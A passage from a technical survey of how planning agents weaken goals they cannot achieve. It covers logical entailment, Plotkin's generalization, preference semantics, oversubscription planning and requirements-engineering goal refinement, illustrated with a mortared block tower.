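Testing entailment between conjunctive goals is NP-complete in the worst case. A substitution is easy to verify once found, but no known method always finds one quickly. Graph colouring shows why. Let h have one variable for each vertex of a graph and an atom touches(u,v) for each pair of neighbouring vertices. Let g consist of the six atoms touches(red,green), touches(green,red) and so on, one for each ordered pair of different colours. A substitution that turns h into part of g is then a colouring of the graph in which neighbours always differ. A fast test for entailment would therefore also quickly decide whether three colours are enough for a graph, which is an NP-complete problem. Chandra and Merlin use a similar construction to show that simplifying a query is hard.

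This rarely matters for goals of ordinary size. Krötzsch (2019) points out in *Database Theory* that the input is only the two queries, not the database, and that the test takes polynomial time when the query that must match, here h, is tree-shaped. The three-block stack has that shape. Deciding whether an agent can reach a goal is PSPACE-complete, so comparing two goals often takes much less computation than finding out whether the agent can achieve either.

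Comparing conditions can be harder in richer languages. Suciu (2026), in *Advanced QP*, notes that no algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary queries in SQL, the standard database language, are equivalent. A planner with a fixed list of objects could still compare any two goals by checking every state, but there are many. Four blocks give 16 possible on atoms and so 65,536 sets of atoms, though most of these are physically impossible.

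### Plotkin's least generalization

Plotkin (1970), in *A Note on Inductive Generalization*, had used the same matching test seven years earlier for a different purpose. He wanted a rule that could generalize from two observations, for example from two bits of iron that each melted at 419°C to the statement that any bit of iron melts when heated to 419°C. He wrote such statements as clauses, which are atoms or negated atoms joined by "or". A clause C subsumes a clause D if Cσ ⊆ D for some substitution σ, and he then calls C more general than D.

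On paper this is the test for goals, but the logic runs the other way:

| | Plotkin's clauses | Conjunctive goals |
|---|---|---|
| What joins the atoms | "or" | "and" |
| What a variable means | every object | some object |
| Effect of adding an atom | weaker | stronger |
| Effect of turning a constant into a variable | stronger | weaker |
| If Xσ ⊆ Y | X entails Y | Y entails X |

A clause can entail another without subsuming it, but for conjunctive goals the two relations coincide. Plotkin chose subsumption because it was easier to work with, and he didn't yet know whether entailment between clauses was decidable.

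Plotkin also showed how to compute the least generalization of two clauses, which later writers call the least general generalization. This is a generalization of both that is itself less general than any other. For goals, it is the strongest conjunctive goal that both of them entail. Take two deliveries by the same truck:

- g1 = {package(p1), at(p1,Paris), at(truck1,Paris)}
- g2 = {package(p2), at(p2,Lyon), at(truck1,Lyon)}

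The procedure pairs each atom of g1 with each atom of g2 that has the same predicate. It replaces differing terms with a variable, using the same variable whenever the same pair of terms recurs.

| Atom from g1 | Atom from g2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| package(p1) | package(p2) | package(x) |
| at(p1,Paris) | at(p2,Lyon) | at(x,y) |
| at(p1,Paris) | at(truck1,Lyon) | at(u,y) |
| at(truck1,Paris) | at(p2,Lyon) | at(v,y) |
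| at(truck1,Paris) | at(truck1,Lyon) | at(truck1,y) |

The atoms at(u,y) and at(v,y) are redundant, because truck1 can serve as both u and v. Without them the result is

{package(x), at(x,y), at(truck1,y)},

which means that some package is in the same place as truck1. The shared variable y keeps the package and the truck together, even though neither city has survived. Redundant atoms can be a serious cost in larger cases. Plotkin notes that two clauses with nine literals each, all with the same predicate, give at least 81 literals, which the program must then try to reduce.

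This goal is a poor fallback for either delivery, because a truck parked at the depot beside an undelivered package already satisfies it. The least generalization is least only among the goals that the language can express. If the language allowed "or", the agent could have the goal "g1 or g2", which holds only when at least one of the deliveries is complete.

It does better with the three towers that have one mortared joint each, which the class hierarchy leaves incomparable. Their least generalization, with the redundant atoms removed, is

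{on(A,D), on(C,A), on(B,C), stable-on(x,y)}.

This requires the blocks to be in the right order and at least one joint to have mortar. All three mortared towers satisfy it, and the dry tower doesn't. The agent can adopt this goal and leave the choice of joint to the planner, so the outcome no longer depends on the order in which someone wrote the goals. The planner still has no reason to prefer one joint to another.

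### Rules that produce weaker goals

An agent also needs a way to generate weaker goals, and learning research has a stock of suitable rules. Michalski (1983), in *A theory and methodology of inductive learning*, describes learning as a search through symbolic descriptions that a program generates by applying inference rules to its observations. Four of his generalization rules carry over directly to goals:

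| Rule | Old goal | New goal | Why the old goal entails the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a conjunct | {stable-on(A,D), stable-on(C,A)} | {stable-on(A,D)} | The new goal is a subset of the old one |
| Turn a constant into a variable | {on(A,D)} | {on(A,y)} | D can serve as y |
| Climb a generalization tree | {truck(v), at(v,Paris)} | {vehicle(v), at(v,Paris)} | The domain theory contains truck(x) → vehicle(x) |
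| Widen an interval | 4 ≤ amount(jug) ≤ 6 | 3 ≤ amount(jug) ≤ 7 | Every number from 4 to 6 is also between 3 and 7 |

Only the tree-climbing rule depends on facts about the domain. If the domain theory has no rule that every truck is a vehicle, replacing truck with vehicle isn't a logical weakening, even if the tree places truck under vehicle. The table covers only goals without negation, since weakening a condition under a "not" strengthens the goal.

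When a constant occurs more than once in a goal, it matters whether the same variable replaces every occurrence. For example, A occurs in both atoms of {on(A,D), on(C,A)}. Replacing both occurrences with x gives {on(x,D), on(C,x)}, which still requires a stack with D at the bottom and C at the top. Replacing them with different variables gives {on(x,D), on(C,y)}, which two separate stacks can satisfy.

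A learner that uses these rules draws conclusions that may be false. Given positive examples with the values 3 and 5, for instance, it may close the interval and infer that 4 also qualifies. Michalski contrasts generalization with specialization and reformulation, which preserve truth. An agent that loosens a goal can't be mistaken in the way that a learner can, but it risks achieving something that nobody wanted.

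### Two uses of "generalization" and "abstraction"

Cox and his colleagues took part of their vocabulary from Michalski but use the words differently. According to *Inferential Theory of Learning*, a George Mason University page on Michalski's approach, generalization and specialization change a description's reference set, the set of things it describes. Abstraction and concretion change how much detail it gives about them.

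| Change of goal | Cox and colleagues | Michalski, on the most natural reading |
|---|---|---|
| stable-on(A,D) to on(A,D) | Generalization: the predicate moves up | Abstraction: the same two blocks, in less detail |
| "this truck is in Paris" to "some vehicle is in Paris" | Abstraction: the type of the argument moves up | Generalization: a larger set of things |

The two literatures use the terms in opposite ways for these two examples, so a reader moving between them could easily mistake a change of detail for a change of subject. The logical account avoids this problem by ignoring the distinction, since both moves produce a goal that holds in more states, provided the domain theory contains the necessary rules.

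### Goals as sets of constraints

*Iterative Goal Refinement for Robotics* (Roberts, Vattam and colleagues, 2014) applies a similar idea to robots. It builds on a view of planning as refinement, in which a planner starts with every candidate plan and adds constraints that rule candidates out until it has a solution. In the paper's model, the agent keeps a record for each goal, containing a set of constraints, the possible ways of achieving the goal, the way the agent has currently chosen, and a label for the goal's progress, such as "selected" or "dispatched".

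Their example is a vehicle that has to travel to a point y through wind or water currents. It must stay inside a box (a hard constraint) and should follow a preferred path if it can (a soft constraint). Adding a constraint leaves fewer acceptable ways to reach y, so it moves the goal down the entailment order, and removing one moves the goal up. If the current pushes the vehicle off its path, the agent can repair its plan by setting new bounds or allowing more time. Setting wider bounds is an instance of Michalski's interval rule.

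The model also distinguishes constraints the agent was given, for example by a human operator, from those it added itself. If the agent decided to pick up block A first and this turns out badly, it can remove that constraint as a fallback and still satisfy everything the operator asked for. It weakens the operator's goal only when it removes or loosens a constraint it was given. The agent can also abandon the goal g and form a new goal g′, which g need not entail.

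The constraints in this example concern the whole journey as well as its last state. Entailment extends to such goals if we compare sets of histories instead of sets of states. *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) treats a goal as a set of preferred courses of events and shows how to write many kinds of goal in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually". Suppose an owner wants a tower to stand at all times. If this is too much, the agent could aim to eventually rebuild the tower whenever it falls, or to have it standing at some time. Each of these goals entails the next. A tower that never falls trivially satisfies the second goal, and a tower that is always rebuilt stands at some time.

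### Weaker, but not necessarily worth having

The logical definition requires only that the weaker goal hold whenever the original does. This guarantees that the weaker goal demands nothing beyond the original, but many goals meet that condition. If the goal language includes "or", stable-on(A,D) entails "stable-on(A,D) or C is on the table". C is already on the table in the initial state, so an agent that switched to this weaker goal could stop at once.

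The order also doesn't measure how good a weaker goal is. The dry tower is a weakening of the mortared one even if the owner needs a tower that can hold a lamp in the wind and the dry one can't. A steel pole might hold the lamp well, but a standing pole and a mortared tower don't entail each other, so the order gives no reason to choose the pole as a fallback.

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues require that a goal represent courses of events that the agent has chosen to put effort into bringing about, which points to another gap. An agent that works towards stable-on(A,D) hasn't chosen to work towards everything that this goal entails. For example, it entails on(z,D), "some block is on D", which may be only a side effect for this agent. This is still a valid weakening by entailment, and the agent can achieve it by putting B on D, which doesn't help an owner who wanted A there.

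## Weaker as less preferred: goals read through preference and utility

An owner who wanted A mortared to D would probably rather have a joint without mortar than no joint. Entailment can't express this ranking, because a goal only divides states into those that satisfy it and those that don't. In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle (1991) point out that this division gives a planner no way to choose between two plans that both achieve the goal, and no guidance when no plan achieves it. They take preference as basic and treat goals as a convenient approximation to it.

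### A goal as a preference with all else equal

They start from a set Ω of outcomes. An outcome can be the state in which a plan ends or the agent's whole history, as long as it determines everything the agent cares about and can affect. The agent's preferences form a total preorder on Ω, so any two outcomes are comparable and ties are possible. The notation ω ≿ ω′ means that ω is at least as good as ω′.

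Wellman and Doyle reject the obvious way to turn a goal into a preference, which is to rank every outcome that satisfies the goal above every outcome that doesn't. Their example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. The monkey might get a few poor bananas after a long wait, or it might get none and win the state lottery ten years later. Many outcomes with bananas are worse than many without, so a monkey that considered only bananas would often choose badly.

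Their definition therefore compares only outcomes that are alike in every other respect. What counts as a respect depends on how somebody describes the outcomes, and they call such a description a framing. Formally, a framing is a one-to-one function

φ: Ω → A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ,

which gives each outcome its own list of attribute values. A framing is exact if every possible list of values describes some outcome.

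To test whether a proposition γ is a goal, we take a framing in which one attribute records whether γ is true, and we lump the other attributes together as the residual. Then γ is a goal in φ when

(γ, b) ≿ (¬γ, b) for every residual value b for which both outcomes exist.

A goal γ is strict if ¬γ is not also a goal, which means the agent strictly prefers γ for at least one value of b. Making a goal true may make no difference, but it can't make things worse while everything else in the framing stays the same.

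### The raincoat

The clause "for which both outcomes exist" looks like a technicality, but it can decide whether something is a goal. Wellman and Doyle show this with three propositions:

- p: I am wearing a raincoat.
- q: I am out in the rain.
- r: My dog has no fleas.

All else equal, the agent prefers r to ¬r and ¬q to q. If it is out in the rain, it prefers to wear the coat; otherwise, it prefers not to. For a given state of the dog, these preferences determine the whole ranking. Staying out of the rain without a coat is best, followed by staying out of the rain with a coat, being in the rain with a coat, and being in the rain without one.

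The exact framing has one attribute for each proposition. Under this framing, ¬q and r are goals. Neither p nor ¬p is a goal, because putting the coat on makes the outcome better in the rain and worse otherwise.

Now describe the same eight outcomes with the attributes p, r, p∧¬q and ¬p∧¬q. Leaving out the dog, the table looks like this:

| Outcome | p | p∧¬q | ¬p∧¬q |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the rain, coat | true | false | false |
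| In the rain, no coat | false | false | false |
| Out of the rain, coat | true | true | false |
| Out of the rain, no coat | false | false | true |

Varying p alone requires two rows that match in the other columns, and only the two rainy rows do. The coat is better in the rain, so p is a goal in this framing, although the agent's preferences haven't changed. If we use p∧q and ¬p∧q instead, only the two rows out of the rain match, and ¬p becomes a goal.

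This problem is general. Wellman and Doyle prove that if neither γ nor ¬γ is a strict goal in some framing, then either the agent is indifferent about γ in every framing, or there are two framings, neither with a superfluous attribute, such that γ is a strict goal in one and ¬γ is a strict goal in the other. However, a goal in an exact framing is a goal in every framing, so the dog's freedom from fleas remains a goal however the outcomes are framed.

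They suggest three repairs for the raincoat example. The agent can build the condition into the goal, as in "I am not out in the rain, or I am wearing a raincoat". It can restrict the goal to outcomes in which it is out in the rain. Or it can adopt the more fundamental goal "I am dry", which is similar to a parent goal.

A preference for mortar, like one for a raincoat, can depend on the weather. The tower's owner might want a mortared joint when it is windy but a dry one on calm days, because she likes to take the tower apart afterwards. With one attribute for the joint and one for the weather, neither stable-on(A,D) nor its negation is a goal.

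Wellman and Doyle rank outcomes, not goals, so "weaker by preference" needs a further definition. A natural definition is that h is weaker than g if, all else equal, the agent prefers outcomes where g holds to outcomes where only h holds. By this definition, on(A,D) is weaker than stable-on(A,D) in windy weather but not on calm days, whereas the entailment between them doesn't depend on the weather. The definition also applies when neither goal entails the other, as with a steel pole and a mortared tower for holding a lamp.

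### From goals back to preferences

An agent with several goals can infer part of its preferences from them. Wellman and Doyle call ω goal-preferred to ω′ when the two have the same residual and ω satisfies every goal that ω′ satisfies. If the framing is exact, all preference orders compatible with the goals agree on precisely these comparisons.

For the tower, if the three stable-on atoms are the goals and everything else is the residual, the result is again the ordering by inclusion. This ordering ranks a tower with one mortared joint at least as high as a dry one but doesn't determine which joint to mortar.

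Even the comparison with the dry tower depends on what is in the residual. An agent that builds a dry tower still has its piece of mortar, while an agent that mortars a joint has used it. If the owner cares about leftover mortar, the two outcomes have different residuals, and the goals alone don't determine which is preferred. A definite choice in such cases requires specifying how strongly the agent prefers each goal and how the goals interact.

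Wellman and Doyle remark that achieving a goal also need not raise the agent's expected utility, because the goal may be connected with other things the agent cares about. In the dog example, suppose the only shop with flea powder is a long walk away, it is pouring, and the agent has lent its raincoat to a friend. A dog without fleas is still a goal, but if the agent hates getting wet more than it hates fleas, going to the shop leaves it worse off. The comparison that defines a goal holds all else equal, but the agent's actions may change other things too.

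### Combining goals with "and" and "or"

Planners constantly join goals together and split them apart, and Wellman and Doyle ask whether these operations yield real goals. Take a framing ⟨γ, γ′, β⟩, where β stands for the remaining attributes. Their Proposition 4 states that if γ is a goal in this framing, then

- γ∧γ′ is a goal in the framing ⟨γ∧γ′, ¬γ∧¬γ′, γ′, β⟩, and
- γ∨γ′ is a goal in the framing ⟨γ∨γ′, ¬γ∨¬γ′, γ′, β⟩.

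The converses fail, and the reason is easiest to see for "or". In the new framing, γ′ is one of the attributes we hold fixed. If γ′ is true, so is γ∨γ′, and we can't vary it. If γ′ is false, γ∨γ′ is true exactly when γ is, so we only compare γ with ¬γ while γ′ is false. In that comparison γ is at least as good because it was already a goal. The argument for "and" is the same except that γ′ is true throughout.

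The converse can fail. Let γ be "C is on A" and γ′ be "A is mortared to D". Suppose the owner wants C on A if A is mortared to D, but would otherwise rather leave C on the table. The conjunction γ∧γ′ is then a goal in its framing, where every comparison assumes that A is mortared to D, but γ is not a goal in the original framing. An agent that runs out of mortar, drops γ′ and keeps γ has weakened its goal in the logical sense, but the owner will like the result less than if the agent had left C on the table.

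Weakening g to "g or h" has a similar problem. Suppose the agent has one piece of mortar, g is stable-on(A,D) and h is stable-on(A,C). The owner ranks three outcomes as follows:

| Rank | Outcome | g | h | g or h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A mortared to D | true | false | true |
| 2 | A on the table, mortar unused | false | false | false |
| 3 | A mortared to C | false | true | true |

The last outcome is the worst because it wastes the mortar and fixes together two blocks that the owner needs separately. In the framing of Proposition 4, the only comparison is between ranks 1 and 2, so "g or h" is a goal. In a framing with the attributes "g or h" and g, the only comparison is between ranks 3 and 2, so "g or h" is not a goal.

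A planner given "g or h" uses neither framing and accepts any plan that makes the formula true. Each disjunct takes two actions to achieve, so the planner could return a plan for either. An agent usually weakens g because it can't achieve it. If D is out of reach, the agent can satisfy "g or h" only by making h true, so it mortars A to C, even though the owner would have preferred that it report failure and stop. The framing in which the disjunction is a goal doesn't help this agent, because it covers only outcomes where h is false.

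### Planners that price goals

An agent could avoid this mistake if it knew how good each outcome was, including the outcome of doing nothing. Planning researchers often supply this information by attaching a number to each goal. Some early planners gave each goal a constant amount of utility. Wellman and Doyle considered this consistent with their own semantics but thought it assumed far more about preferences than people normally mean by having a goal. A constant amount implies, for example, that mortar in the top joint is worth the same whether or not the joints below it have any.

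Research on assigning values to goals grew after *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning* (Smith, 2004) described a common problem at NASA. Telescopes such as Hubble receive far more requests than they can fulfil, and a Mars rover can visit only a few of the rocks that geologists want it to study. In an over-subscription problem, the planner must choose the most valuable set of goals that it can achieve with the available resources.

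Domshlak and Mirkis (2015), in *Deterministic Oversubscription Planning as Heuristic Search*, compare this with three other kinds of planning:

| | Keep the cost low | Keep the cost within a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|
| **The goal must hold** | Classical planning | Cost-bounded planning |
| **Get as much value as possible** | Net-benefit planning | Oversubscription planning |

*Effective Approaches for Partial Satisfaction (Over-Subscription) Planning* (van den Briel et al., 2004) singles out net-benefit planning, in which the quality of a plan π is the value of its final state s minus the plan's cost, u(s) − c(π). In oversubscription planning, the quality is u(s) if c(π) is at most the budget b, and −∞ otherwise.

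Oversubscription and net-benefit planning can give different answers to the same problem. In an example from Domshlak and Mirkis, a truck is at A, two packages are at B, and each package is worth 1 at C. Every action costs 1, and the budget is 4. Delivering one package takes four actions (drive, load, drive, unload), and delivering both takes six. An oversubscription planner delivers one package. A net-benefit planner would stay at A, since delivering one package gives 1 − 4 = −3, delivering both gives 2 − 6 = −4, and doing nothing gives 0.

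Katz and Mirkis explain in *In Search of Tractability for Partial Satisfaction Planning* that oversubscription planning needs a budget because, unlike net-benefit planning, it doesn't treat value and cost as comparable. They also show that the budget can make the problem harder. If no goal affects any other, a net-benefit planner can evaluate each one separately and pursue it if its value exceeds its cost. With a budget, spending on one goal leaves less for the rest, and choosing the best set becomes the knapsack problem, which is NP-complete.

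Choosing among goals is harder when they affect each other. Smith gives the example of a rover with 8 units of energy that can take a sample and a photograph at rock 1 and a photograph at rock 2. Driving from the start to either rock takes 4 units, and driving between the rocks takes 2. A sample takes 3 units and a photograph takes 1. The rover can photograph both rocks with 4 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 8 units. But if we treat each task as a separate trip from the start, the three tasks take 7, 5 and 5 units, and the rover seems able to do only one of them. Smith turns the choice into an orienteering problem, in which a traveller with a fixed amount of fuel collects prizes in different cities, and uses the answer to tell the planner which goals to try and in which order.

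Goal costs are still hard to estimate. In *Strategies to Improve Goal Selection in Satisficing Oversubscription Planning*, Olaya, Riddle and Barley (2025) note that a leading method often underestimates costs because it uses simplified plans, so the planner aims for more goals than its cost limit allows. When they estimated costs from real plans instead, the planner's first plans had higher utility, but the advantage shrank when the planner had more time to improve them.

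### Giving up a goal as an action with a cost

Goals with prices don't necessarily need a special planner. Keyder and Geffner (2009), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, show how to translate any net-benefit problem into an ordinary one that has only hard goals and action costs. A soft goal is an atom p that the agent may leave false, at the loss of its utility u(p). The translation goes as follows:

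1. For each soft goal p, add a new hard goal p′.
2. Add an action collect(p), which costs 0, requires p to be true, and achieves p′.
3. Add an action forgo(p), which costs u(p), requires p to be false, and achieves p′.
4. Add an action "end", after which the agent can perform only collect and forgo actions.

Every plan π for the original problem then extends to a plan π′ for the new one. Since the utility of π is the total utility of the soft goals it achieves minus its cost c(π), we get

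c(π′) = c(π) + (sum of u(p) over the soft goals that π misses)
= (sum of u(p) over all soft goals) − u(π).

The first term on the last line is the same for every plan, so the lowest-cost plan for the new problem gives the highest-utility plan for the old one.

Suppose we score the tower at one point for each block in it and one for each mortared joint. We assign 2 to on(A,D) (one each for A and D), 1 each to on(C,A) and on(B,C), and 1 to each of the three stable-on atoms, for a total of 7. Let ordinary actions cost nothing, and let the mortar action add on as well as stable-on. With one piece of mortar, the agent can build the whole tower and mortar one joint, forgoing two stable-on atoms at a cost of 1 each. The total cost is 2, which is 7 minus the tower's utility of 5. Doing nothing would cost 7.

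In effect, p′ is the weaker goal "p, or accept a penalty of u(p)". It also has the form "g or h", but the planner chooses the second option only when that lowers the plan's total cost. If the costs reflect what the owner wants, an optimal planner can't produce an outcome worse than doing nothing, because doing nothing is one of the plans it compares.

Keyder and Geffner tested the translation on problems from the 2008 International Planning Competition. The best planner designed for soft goals found optimal plans for 71 of 180 problems, while a standard cost-optimal planner found them for 78 of the translated versions. In a test of planners that don't guarantee optimal plans, a standard planner produced the best plan on nearly nine-tenths of 110 translated problems, almost three times as many as the best planner for soft goals.

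They also extend the method to formulas and to penalties. A designer could, for example, set a penalty of 10 for any state in which C is on A and A has no mortar. This partly answers the objection to constant utilities, since values assigned to combinations of atoms can represent how goals interact. But someone still has to identify the combinations and choose the numbers.

*Oversubscription Planning as Classical Planning with Multiple Cost Functions* (Katz, Keyder and colleagues, 2019) adapts the translation to problems with a budget by giving each action two costs. The planner minimizes the cost that measures lost utility and keeps the ordinary cost within the budget.

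### Finding what to give up

Prices determine which goals to give up, but an owner may also want to know why the agent can't achieve them all. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) defines two kinds of set that answer this. A minimal unsolvable subset is a set of goals that the agent can't achieve together, though it could achieve the rest if it dropped any one of them. A minimal correction set is a set of goals that the agent can drop to make the remaining goals achievable, where dropping only some of the set would not be enough. For the mortared tower with one piece of mortar, any two stable-on atoms form a minimal unsolvable subset. Any two also form a minimal correction set, since dropping one still leaves two joints to mortar. The minimal correction sets are always the minimal sets that share at least one goal with every minimal unsolvable subset, so an agent can calculate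 them from those subsets.

These sets contain only goals from the original list. If the list is the three stable-on atoms, the agent can drop two of them, but it has no goal of stacking the blocks dry instead. Oversubscription planning likewise amounts to retraction unless the designer also lists the weaker goals, as in the pricing rule for the tower, which includes the on atoms.

An agent that already has a plan may prefer to shorten it instead of starting again. *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions* (2026) studies how to remove actions from a plan until it fits a budget while keeping as much utility as possible. Deciding whether some reduction reaches a given utility is NP-complete.

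Planning also takes time, and having a fallback can change how an agent should use that time. Coles, Karpas and colleagues (2026), in *Situated Planning with Soft Goals*, define a plan's cost as the utility of the soft goals it misses. In their example, a planner has time to develop only one of two partial plans. One will certainly lead to a plan with a cost of 15. The other has an even chance of leading to a plan with a cost of 5 and otherwise leads to nothing. Ending with no plan has a cost of 100.

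| | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| No plan in hand | 15 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 100 = 52.5 |
| A plan with cost 20 in hand | 15 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 20 = 12.5 |

A planner that already has a mediocre plan should risk a more ambitious one. A weaker goal that the agent knows it can achieve is therefore useful even if the agent never settles for it, because the agent can fall back on it if the riskier attempt fails.

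### The scored towers

The scoring rule for the tower comes from a 2017 experiment by Cox, Dannenhauer and Kondrakunta to test goal transformation. They ran their MIDCA agent 260 times, varying the amount of mortar and the number of goals. The agent always started with the goal of building mortared towers. In one condition it could generalize its goals, and in the other its goals were fixed. They reported each score as a percentage of the points for a full set of mortared towers.

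When there was enough mortar, the two conditions gave the same scores. When mortar was scarce, the agent that could change its goals scored higher, and the scores of the agent with fixed goals fell to zero. The four-block tower shows why. By the scoring rule, it gives these results:

| Mortar | Agent | Points for blocks | Points for joints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three pieces | Either | 4 | 3 | 7 |
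| One piece | Changes its goal | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| One piece | Keeps its goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent with the fixed goal gets nothing because its planner finds no plan, so it never picks up a block. The experiment therefore shows that, for many combinations of goals and mortar, MIDCA can detect a failure to plan, find a goal it can achieve, and achieve it.

It is much weaker evidence that on(A,D) is a good replacement for stable-on(A,D), because the scoring rule already assumes this by giving a completely dry tower 4 of the 7 points. The rule also makes the assumption Wellman and Doyle objected to, since each mortared joint adds one point regardless of the others.

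The size of the advantage depends on how much a mortared joint is worth. If it were worth k points instead of one, the tower with one mortared joint would earn (4 + k)/(4 + 3k) of the maximum. This is 71% for k = 1 and 41% for k = 10, and approaches one third as k grows. The agent that changes its goal still does better as long as partial towers are worth anything. If the owner has no use for a tower unless every joint has mortar, both agents score zero. If the owner puts a lamp on the tower and the loose joints give way, breaking the lamp, the agent that did nothing does better.

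The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the class hierarchy. An optimal oversubscription planner given the scoring rule as its soft goals would also earn 5 points with one piece of mortar, without a tree of predicates. A better test of the hierarchy would use a score that doesn't depend on counting blocks and joints, such as whether a lamp on top of the tower is still standing after a windy night. MIDCA's tower has mortar only in its top joint, so it might do no better on that test than one without mortar.

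## Weaker as contributing less to a parent goal: refinement trees and the reasons for goals

The owner wanted the mortar so that the lamp would stay up, and she can judge any fallback tower by whether it would still hold the lamp, without counting blocks and joints. On this fourth account, one goal is weaker than another if it contributes less to the parent goal, which is the goal the agent adopted the original to help achieve.

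The most exact version of the idea comes from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that determines what a system must do, and why, before anyone designs it. Requirements engineers use goals to check that their list of requirements is complete and to justify each requirement.

### Subgoals and the parent they entail

Engineers using the KAOS method link their goals in a network. They extend it downwards by asking how the system could achieve a goal, and upwards by asking why anyone wants it (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 2000, *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*). In one example, an ambulance service must respond to each call by mobilizing, within three minutes, an ambulance that can reach the scene within eleven. This goal has three subgoals: somebody files the incident, the service allocates an ambulance, and the allocated ambulance gets its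 crew and destination.

Subgoals SG₁, …, SGₙ refine a parent goal PG, given a domain theory D, when

{SG₁, …, SGₙ, D} ⊨ PG and
{SG₁, …, SGₙ, D} ⊭ false,

where ⊨ means "entails". Alrajeh, van Lamsweerde and colleagues (2016), in *Risk-Driven Revision of Requirements Models*, call the first condition completeness and the second consistency. Without the second, on(A,B) and on(B,A) would together refine every goal, because contradictory goals entail everything.

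Every refinement therefore needs a proof. In *Formal Refinement Patterns for Goal-Driven Requirements Elaboration*, Darimont and van Lamsweerde (1996) saved engineers some of this work by proving general patterns they could reuse. In the milestone pattern, a system goes from condition P to condition T through an intermediate condition M. If we write P ⇒ T for "whenever P holds, T holds", then P ⇒ M and M ⇒ T entail P ⇒ T.

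The word "parent" now has two meanings. In a class hierarchy, stable-on(A,D) entails its parent on(A,D) by itself, given the rule that whatever is stably on a block is on it. In a refinement network, the subgoals usually entail the parent only together. For example, mortaring one joint of a four-block tower doesn't make the tower firm, but mortaring all three might.

The entailment is also only as good as the domain theory. Van Lamsweerde and Letier discuss an aircraft whose software must make reverse thrust available whenever the plane is moving on the runway. With the milestone pattern, this goal has two subgoals:

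- moving on the runway ⇒ wheels turning
- wheels turning ⇒ reverse thrust available

The software is responsible for the second subgoal, and the first is an assumption about planes. But on a wet runway a plane can slide without its wheels turning. The software then satisfies its subgoal, and the pilot has no reverse thrust. The example is based on a real incident.

### When an obstacle blocks a subgoal

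Van Lamsweerde and Letier observe that engineers' first lists of goals tend to be too ideal. They call a condition O an obstacle to a goal G when

{O, D} ⊨ ¬G and
{O, D} ⊭ false.

In other words, the obstacle rules out the goal, and the domain theory allows the obstacle to happen.

An engineer can find obstacles by negating the goal and working backwards through the domain theory. For the tower, the negated goal is "some joint never gets mortar". The domain theory contains the fact that a mortared joint uses up a piece of mortar, so a shortage of mortar is an obstacle. Van Lamsweerde and Letier applied this method to the London Ambulance Service, whose dispatching system failed twice in the autumn of 1992. Their obstacles covered the problems that had occurred and many that hadn't. This is modest evidence for the method, because they had reconstructed the service's goals from the official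 report on those failures.

Once engineers have found an obstacle, they can try to prevent it, make it rarer (as libraries do with fines for late books), or tolerate it. They can also weaken the goal until the obstacle no longer contradicts it. In KAOS this takes two steps, which van Lamsweerde and Letier illustrate with a system for scheduling meetings. Two of its goals are

- intended ⇒ ◊(informed and convenient)
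- intended and informed and convenient ⇒ ◊participates

where ◊ means "now or at some later time". Together they imply that everyone the organizer wants at the meeting eventually takes part, provided that nobody drops off the list in the meantime. The obstacle is that some people hear about the meeting too late.

The first step replaces "informed" in the second goal with "informed in time", meaning at least N days before the meeting. The new goal is weaker because it doesn't cover people who are informed late. The second step makes the same replacement everywhere else in the network. The first goal then requires the organizer to inform everybody at least N days ahead, so weakening the second goal has strengthened the first. If the organizer can meet this deadline, everyone still takes part. Otherwise, the parent goal must be weakened too.

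Skipping the second step can be dangerous. Alrajeh and colleagues use the example of a car that should release its handbrake within three seconds if, and only if, the driver wants to start. The designers refine this into a chain of three subgoals:

1. The driver presses the accelerator exactly when he or she wants to start.
2. The motor revs exactly when the driver has pressed the accelerator.
3. The handbrake releases exactly when the motor revs.

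The air conditioning also makes the motor rev, which is an obstacle to the second subgoal. An engineer could weaken that subgoal to "the motor revs only if the driver has pressed the accelerator or the air conditioning has started". The air conditioning no longer violates the subgoal, but the three subgoals no longer entail their parent. When the air conditioning starts, the motor revs and the handbrake releases, although nobody wants to drive.

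Alrajeh and colleagues wrote a program that revises the blocked goal and carries the change through the rest of the network. For the handbrake, it produces a chain that runs through an electronic button and a brake controller instead of the accelerator and the motor. All three subgoals change, but the top goal stays the same.

They call a revision safe if it meets the following conditions:

- The new goal is consistent with the domain theory.
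- The obstacle no longer rules out the new goal, or any other goal that the engineers changed.
- Every refinement in the network is complete and consistent.

These conditions don't protect the purpose of the network. Suppose an engineer replaced every goal in it with "true". No obstacle can rule out "true", and "true" entails "true", so the revision would be safe. It would also satisfy the further requirement that the new goals allow whatever behaviour the old ones allowed when the obstacle was absent. Only the last requirement, that the revised network differ as little as possible from the original, excludes this revision, and the user must choose the measure of difference.

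The same procedure applies to the tower. Suppose the top goal is that the lamp stays up on windy nights, and its subgoals are that the tower survives a shake and that the lamp is fixed to the top block. If the agent weakens the joints from stable-on to on, they no longer entail that the tower survives a shake. The agent can repair this by strengthening another part of the network, for instance by adding a windbreak so that nothing shakes the tower. Otherwise it has to weaken the next goal up, to "the tower stands on calm days", and then the top goal, to "the lamp stays up on calm nights". The owner can then see that the shortage of mortar means giving up the goal of keeping the lamp up on windy nights.

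Van Lamsweerde and Letier also describe responses that keep the original goal and add another for when the obstacle occurs. A restoration goal requires the system to achieve the original goal again within a reasonable time. For example, a builder could stack the blocks dry now and mortar them when more mortar arrives. Weak mitigation requires a weaker version of the goal. In the meeting example, people who learn of a conflict at the last minute must either attend or send an excuse. Strong mitigation achieves the parent goal in another way, such as getting the miners out when a mine floods.

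Weak mitigation adds an "or" to the goal, just as an agent does when it weakens stable-on(A,D) to "stable-on(A,D) or C is on the table". Both are valid logical weakenings. But an excuse serves part of the purpose of attending, since the organizer learns from it who is coming, while having block C on the table does nothing for a lamp.

### One step, two parents

The network also provides a test for any proposed fallback: put the new goal in place of the old one and check whether the subgoals still entail the parent. For the tower, take a domain theory with four rules:

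- stable-on(x,y) → on(x,y)
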